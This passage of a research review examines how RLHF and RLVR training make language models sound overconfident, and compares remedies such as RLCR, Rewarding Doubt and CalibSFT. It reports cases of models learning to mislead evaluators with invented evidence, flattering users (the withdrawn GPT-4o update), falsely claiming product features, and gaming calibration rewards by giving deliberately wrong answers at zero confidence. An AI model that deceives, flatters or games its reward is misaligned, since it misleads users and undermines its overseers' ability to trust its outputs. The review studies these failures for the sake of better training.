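The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", paired with openings of possible answers based on 30 common phrasings. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the standard loss for training reward models, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain version.

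The comparison data behind that reward model show a less extreme bias. Raters mildly disliked hedges and did not favour emphasis. Across four datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones by 9%.

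If raters mainly liked emphasis, they would produce boastful assistants, and readers might learn to discount the boasts. Because raters dislike hedges, assistants instead learn to give plain statements with no sign of confidence, which is roughly what the same study found. Only about 5% of answers expressed a level of confidence when the prompt didn't ask for one. When prompts did ask, 20% of answers contained emphatic phrases and 14% contained hedges. The reward model's scores fit both results, since plain statements score best where the prompt allows them and emphatic statements score better than hedged ones where it doesn't. Removing boasts from the training data would therefore leave most of the problem in place, particularly as people rely on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones.

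*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such a small bias can change an assistant's behaviour so much. The paper is about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its main theorem covers any trait that an answer can have or lack. Training makes the trait more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average value of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the factor in the sharpening formula, than answers without it. The change is small if nearly all or nearly none of the starting model's answers have the trait.

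Suppose the starting model hedges 30% of its answers to some kind of question, and raters shown the same answer with and without the hedge prefer the unhedged version 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly gives the unhedged version an extra ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. With $\beta = 1$, the best possible policy still hedges 26% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it hedges 5% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ less than 1%. When $\beta$ is small, a slight preference for unhedged answers is therefore enough to nearly eliminate hedging, even on questions where doubt is warranted.

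The OpenAssistant reward model is old and small, so its scores might not reflect how current ones behave. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four newer reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They used questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the options. A good reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they scored it above a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

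Length does not seem to explain why reward models give hedged answers lower scores. A hedge adds a few words, and several newer reward models penalise long answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected an earlier bias towards length. But the OpenAssistant model gives long answers higher scores and still gives hedged answers lower ones.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. They measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models preferred the direct version when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they had not. Accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected scores. They tested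 reward models rather than people, so their results do not show whether human raters still dislike hedges as they did in the older datasets.

### Are raters right to dislike hedges?

The raters may have had good reason to penalise hedging. When an assistant hedges on easy and hard questions alike, the hedge gives the reader no information, and a rater is right to mark the answer down.

Hedges do generally carry some information, however. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that when models were prompted to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because raters who reject hedged answers may just be rejecting wrong ones. A rater who can't check the facts might have to choose between a hedged and an emphatic answer with those success rates. If exactly one of them is right,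 and the two are otherwise independent, it is the emphatic one 71% of the time, so picking that one is sensible. The comparison datasets can't be used to separate this inference from a dislike of hedging, because the two texts in a pair usually differ in content as well as tone.

Raters can sensibly prefer unhedged answers, because those have been right more often, but this preference can still be a bad training signal. A model can drop "I'm not sure, but" without improving the answer that follows, and it then gets the higher reward anyway. As more wrong answers lose their hedges, the absence of a hedge becomes a weaker sign that an answer is right. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalised hedged answers that were otherwise identical to unhedged ones, even when the answers were right.

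The objection may well explain how the bias got into the data, but it doesn't make the bias harmless. It does count against any remedy that rewards all hedging. Hedges are worth protecting only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### The same answer with a different number attached

Leng and colleagues ran a similar test with numbers instead of hedges. They used RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is better than the other. They added to each response an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, followed by a random score unrelated to the response (7 to 10 for high confidence, 0 to 3 for low).

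The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, before and after one of the remedies described below. The percentages exclude ties.

| Comparison | Original reward model | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response, no scores attached | 83% | 82% |
| Prefers the better response when it has a low score and the worse one a high score | 48% | 69% |
| Better response against itself: prefers the high score | 97% | 64% |
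| Worse response against itself: prefers the high score | 94% | 38% |

Some preference for high confidence scores is reasonable. One response was an ordinary explanation of how to clean a car, where "Confidence: 2" would look strange. But the original reward model also preferred the high score on 94% of the worse responses. With misleading scores attached, it picked the better response slightly less often than chance.

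Raters can't have directly taught the reward model to prefer high confidence scores, since ordinary comparison data rarely contain such scores. The preference must have come from something else in the data, perhaps a general preference for confident wording. Leng and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify the source.

### Two remedies and what they achieved

Leng and colleagues' two remedies modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Neither requires labels showing which answers are true.

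PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes a finished reward model and trains it further on responses with random scores attached, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big)\Big].$$

In the brackets, $y_w$ is the response that won the original comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The symbols $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores. The first term raises the reward for high confidence on winning responses, and the second raises the reward for low confidence on losing ones. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect.

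PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence score from the assistant's reply, has the reward model judge the bare answer, and compares the result $\hat r$ with a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the running average is 0.5, an answer with a bare reward of 1 earns 1.4 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.6 when it states 10%. An answer with a bare reward of 0 earns −0.4 at 90% and 0.4 at 10%. Confidence now pays only on answers that the reward model considers better than usual.

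Leng and colleagues tried both remedies on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also ran plain PPO, and a version that kept the biased reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics with reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
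|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 54.8% | 0.437 | 0.51 | 98.5% |
| Plain PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 0.52 | 99.6% |
| PPO asking for confidence, biased reward | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 0.55 | 96.1% |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.56 | 91.8% |

Plain PPO lowered ECE here from 0.437 to 0.257. Judging by the last column, ECE fell because accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, not because the model became less confident. When a model is overconfident at every level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average stated confidence. If that applies here, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was already about 98.5%, and plain PPO raised it to 99.6%.

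Leng and colleagues describe plain PPO as worsening calibration relative to the fine-tuned model it started from, but in their main results ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons and rose in 11. AUROC fell in 15. RLHF therefore does not always make stated confidence worse as measured by ECE. Their evidence that the reward is biased is much stronger than their evidence that ordinary training raises ECE.

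The clearest sign of that bias comes from the version that was asked to state its confidence during training but kept the original reward model. On an object-counting task without reasoning, Llama 3 8B was right 50.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model would get these scores by claiming full confidence on every question, which is the policy that follows from the two-line argument.

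The remedies lowered ECE relative to plain PPO, PPO-C in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M in 23. General conversational ability changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after plain PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimisation also cut Mistral 7B's ECE on mathematics with reasoning from 0.418 to 0.189.

Discrimination improved much less. AUROC rose in 13 of the 24 comparisons with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C, and it never exceeded 0.70. So the remedies mostly lowered the models' stated confidence, and only sometimes helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even the lowered confidence could be far too high. When Llama 3 8B had to answer mathematics questions without reasoning, the PPO-C version was right 10% of the time but still claimed about 91% confidence.

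Another weakness of PPO-C's formula is that the expected reward is linear in $s$, so the best stated confidence is always at one end of the scale. It is the maximum for answers expected to score above the running average and the minimum for the rest. When the model's confidence is 70%, there is no gain from stating 70%. Both remedies also use the reward model's or the raters' verdict as the standard for a good answer, so they will reward confidence in a plausible mistake if raters have approved it.

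Newer reward models do somewhat better on the numerical test, but unevenly. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, and measured how strongly each reward model's preferred label correlated with whether the answer was correct. The correlation ranged from almost zero for the old OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the best of the newer ones. Subtracting the component of internal activity linked to these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, so a correction for this bias evidently has to be tuned to each reward model.

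### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Besides sounding confident, an assistant can make an answer look right and earn approval by arguing more coherently or making up evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training produces such answers and whether they fool people.

In one task, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on this task with two reward models, one that imitated human judgments of such arguments and one that had learned from general chatbot comparisons. The second task was programming, where the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then recruited 35 people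 to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. They paid more for correct judgments.

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely moved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more of the wrong outputs:

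| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of human approval, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

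On passages, the evaluators went from catching more than half of the errors to catching about a third. At that lower rate, a confident tone increases the reward for every answer in the simple model of a rater above. Training on human approval can in this way weaken the checking it depends on.

How far the result applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. In an assessment using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages were judged to lack enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. With no way to find or recognise the right answer, the model could improve only by sounding better. In their own run with the original setup, it gave the same answer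 letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated the experiment with a reward based on general comparisons. They switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason first, and gave the whole passage to both the assistant and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original effect depends on details of the setup beyond the missing text. They also found a milder version of the same flaw in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

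Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators in realistic settings also have incomplete information. The critics answered that the published account doesn't mention the truncation, and that the human judges in the earlier work had other aids that the reward model lacked. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators and ran only one of the three settings.

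The study is weak evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. The critics have the better case here, because a competent developer would try to give the model the text it is being asked about. But the study did find that real people accepted more wrong answers from a model whose reward could not reflect whether its answers were true. Some practical questions pose nearly the same problem. For example, a rater or reward model without a patient's history and medications can't assess whether advice about her potassium result is right for her, and will have to score it by how it sounds.

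Chandna and colleagues also distinguish feedback from paid annotators, who have instructions and time to check answers, from feedback that ordinary users give while using a product. They accept that optimising for user feedback has caused misleading behaviour in products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a regression in behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. The GPT-4o case concerned flattery rather than stated confidence, but in both cases an answer gains an advantage by pleasing people at the moment they rate it.

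### Asking for approval after the outcome

People usually rate an assistant's advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this feedback foresight, because the rater has to predict whether the advice will work. The assistant's own words influence that prediction, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by making the rater more optimistic without improving the outcome. One response is to ask for the rating later, once the rater knows the outcome.

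Their alternative is hindsight feedback. After the conversation, the user makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater judges the assistant only after that. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The simulating model isn't given what the assistant told the user about the product, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

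The main test used a shopping assistant whose customers wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the specifications. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, buying a product without the feature was worth −1, and buying one with it was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. For training, Liang and colleagues used a language model as both customer and rater.

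When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and value rose.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from Llama 3 8B, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

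| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, people rated the two assistants almost equally, with a slightly higher rating for the worse one, which was trained on immediate feedback. On average, its customers would have done better to buy nothing, and their first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions. A developer who looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

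The human results are strong evidence about these two assistants, but weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it. A simulated rater gave the feedback in training and could not check the specifications, which makes exaggeration unusually likely to earn a high rating. The benefit of training on hindsight did carry over to other tasks. Although both versions had trained only on shopping, the one trained on hindsight scored 0.52 on a test of factual question answering, compared with 0.41 for the base assistant and 0.38 for the version trained on immediate feedback.

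Shopping also suits the method because a single fact determines whether the purchase was good, and the buyer learns it at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages or long-term consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Medical advice often involves such decisions. If the woman waits until Monday and feels fine, she may conclude that the assistant was right, though the same advice might have been dangerous for one in fifty patients with her result. To learn how confident to sound, an assistant would need hindsight feedback on many such patients, including the few who came to harm.

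## Rewards for correct answers, and scoring rules that make honest confidence pay

Training a model against an answer key can leave it sounding sure of everything, just as training on human ratings can. The key removes any reward for merely looking right. But if the reward depends only on the key, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt gets none.

### Why guessing pays

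Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps confident falsehoods persist. A model's best guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns none. On average, guessing therefore scores better than abstaining for any $p$ above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date is right about once in 365 tries.

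Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, and on average scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

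Good calibration in the base model doesn't prevent these falsehoods. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible birthdays is well calibrated, but nearly every date it produces is wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its test scores.

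The argument also depends on developers choosing data, methods and releases partly by test scores, since tests only measure models. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. Some evidence suggests that models fail to use information they have. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal scores that ten models gave to response openings that answer a question and to openings that decline to answer. The difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

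### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty $L$, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 9, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, and the model that guesses falls to −260.

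Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question. A model needs this information to set its level of caution, and stating it also lets evaluators test the model at several thresholds.

A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this with four commercial models and 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and raised the other three models' scores too.

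So the scoring rule can determine whether an honest method looks like an improvement. But telling the models the rule didn't make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### What RLVR does to confidence

RLVR usually trains models on the same score that tests use, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Many RLVR recipes now also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective limits the sharpening described earlier. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence either, so making that confidence informative doesn't increase the reward.

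Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics in this way. Its average internal confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 across five sets of problems because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. To separate the two effects, they also measured the gap only where confidence exceeded accuracy, and that gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The same gap shrank for stated confidence, from 0.426 to 0.363, but AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, which made stated confidence almost useless for picking out errors.

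Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a more extreme case. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model often lacked information. RLVR raised accuracy from 40% to 63%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six unfamiliar question sets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both settings, the trained model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100% and its AUROC is 0.50, as would happen if it claimed full confidence in every answer.

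In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. In these results, calibration worsened only on unfamiliar questions, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). A stronger criticism is that stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones on either familiar or unfamiliar questions.

An Amazon-led comparison shows that another kind of training on the same answers can have a very different effect. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, took three Qwen3 assistants and trained each on 500 examples per task, either by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer or by RLVR. They used the probability of the final answer as the confidence. These are the results for the smallest model, trained on common-sense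 questions and also tested on an unfamiliar set of science questions:

| Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar task | ECE, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 0.299 | 78.8% | 0.190 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.2% | 0.046 |
| RLVR | 73.7% | 0.244 | 86.2% | 0.115 |

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the logarithmic loss, a proper scoring rule, so theory predicts its low expected calibration error (ECE). But the models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which lowered ECE by about as much as it raised accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that RLVR did not remove overconfidence, but it is poor evidence that RLVR caused it.

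The RLVR models also reasoned before answering, while the fine-tuned ones did not. By the time a model writes its answer letter, its reasoning has usually already determined which letter it will choose, so that letter's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, about 95% to 100% of the final answers had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, and these models rarely produced answers with moderate confidence.

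### A reward that pays for the true probability

Damani and colleagues' remedy, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $c$ after its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

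$$p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)\,c^2 \;=\; 2pc - c^2 \;=\; p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the answer's chance of being right. That maximum is $p^2$, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

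The reward needs the correctness term. Without it, a model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct scores $-p(1-p)$ on average. This reaches its maximum of zero when $p$ is either 0 or 1, so a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

Adding the correctness term does not make every proper scoring rule safe. Suppose the reward is correctness plus $\ln c$ for a right answer, or $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, but the expected reward is now

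$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model can earn a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates where this happens for a range of rewards. With the logarithmic rule, an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when its chance of success is above about 65%. Doubling the weight of the squared error creates the same problem when the chance of success is below 50%.

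| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues then tested whether models find these loopholes, mainly with Qwen2.5 3B. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. When they rewarded correctness plus the logarithmic score, accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs fell to 2% for the hardest questions and 20% for the easiest, compared with 21% and 63% under a plain correctness reward. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems but did almost no harm on ordinary multi-paragraph questions.

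For a user, "Unknown" at zero confidence is much safer than a confident mistake, but the model also stopped answering questions it could have learned to answer. The RLCR reward and a logarithmic score scaled down to about a fifth of its weight both kept accuracy close to that of the plain correctness reward. With the scaled-down score, a deliberate error earns more reward than trying to answer only when the chance of being right is around 1% or less.

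### From one threshold to all of them

Tan and colleagues also prove that such rewards are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Imagine many quizzes, each with its own threshold $t$ and penalty $t/(1-t)$. The model answers in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence $c$ and abstains in the others. If each quiz has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

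and a wrong one costs

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = c^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. In effect, RLCR trains a model for users whose stakes it doesn't know.

The weights matter for high-stakes use because quizzes with thresholds above 90% make up only 1% of the total weight. A model that states 99% when the truth is 95% understates its error rate by a factor of five, but loses only $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ in expected reward. The woman with the blood test needs to tell 90% from 99.9%, but a model that confused the two would lose less than 0.01.

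Other rewards punish confident errors more heavily. Tan and colleagues tested one that, for a stated confidence $c$, gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It also gives the highest expected reward for honest confidence and no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but it penalises stating 99% instead of an honest 95% about 25 times as heavily. Across their experiments, rewards that penalise overstatement more than understatement tended to produce less overconfident models. However, a reward with the right optimum can still be hard to train with. On one set of mathematics problems, this one led to 33% accuracy on the easiest questions, compared with 53% under the plain correctness reward.

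### How well the trained models do

RLCR worked very well on the kinds of questions Damani and colleagues used in training. They compared it with RLVR and with an alternative that uses more compute, training a second language model to judge the RLVR model's answers.

| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
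| RLVR with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Under RLCR, the model analysed its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this step explains only a little of the improvement in calibration. Giving the ordinary RLVR model the same instructions reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

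On the unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's discrimination was almost as good as on the trained task, but its ECE was seven times as high. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often high in absolute terms and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but closes the loophole differently. The model answers first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows, so it can't reinforce deliberate errors. On trivia questions, this cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. Leng and colleagues' two remedies, which rely on a reward model's judgment, left ECE at 0.33 and 0.36 in the same test.

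The researchers then gave the trivia-trained model medical exam questions. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and AUROC rose from 0.51, hardly better than chance, to 0.66. This is the most encouraging result for medical use, since the model had not been trained to express confidence on medical questions. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

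### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. In an overconfident model, right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers more common also tends to raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and applies each reward only to its own part of the text. The confidence target combines whether that answer was right with how often the model's other attempts at the question were right.

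On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. Much of RLCR's lower accuracy could come from having to state a confidence rather than from its combined reward, since plain RLVR scored 60.4% without stating a confidence and 57.4% when it had to state one.

Other comparisons also show little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. RLCR's accuracy was within a percentage point of RLVR's in Damani and colleagues' main test, and Tan and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy under the two rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) retested the methods on mathematics and reported accuracies of 65.3% for RLCR, 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for RLVR. Ma and colleagues may be right that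 the two goals conflict at some points in training, but the proof for RLCR shows that they are compatible at the optimum, and most experiments come close to it.

DCPO also has a flaw that RLCR avoids, because it penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which ones. If the target gives equal weight to whether the attempt is right and to the 70% average, it is 85% for right attempts and 35% for wrong ones. The model then minimises its average penalty by always stating 85%, the more common target, instead of 70%.

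### A lower tone or better judgment?

The retest by Wang and colleagues is the best check on whether these gains carry over, because it compared several training methods on the same model, Qwen3 8B, with the same mathematics problems. It also identified an obstacle the methods share: before reinforcement learning, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence level in proportion to how often the model states it, so it rarely strengthens levels the model rarely uses. After RLCR, accuracy differed by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, while average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

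The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response was right, or 0 if it was wrong. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

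These are the average results on eight sets of general questions, after training only on mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
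| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.739 |
| DCPO | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE, but the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence fell from about 92% to 72%. The fine-tuning had therefore mostly lowered the confidence it stated. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80, so the fine-tuning did make the model somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this did not carry over to other subjects.

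Reinforcement learning with a confidence reward improved both measures, and starting from CalibSFT improved them further. But discrimination improved only modestly, with AUROC on unfamiliar questions rising from 0.66 to 0.74 at best. As in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, withholding the least confident answers would still discard many correct ones, and these models start with an error rate above 50%.

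### Advice without an answer key

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, DCPO and CalibSFT all need every answer used in training to be marked correct or incorrect. For a sum or a trivia question, a program can do this by comparing the answer with a stored one. The "unfamiliar" questions in these experiments had stored answers too. Even the medical exam questions came with the relevant facts and a list of options, one of which was correct.

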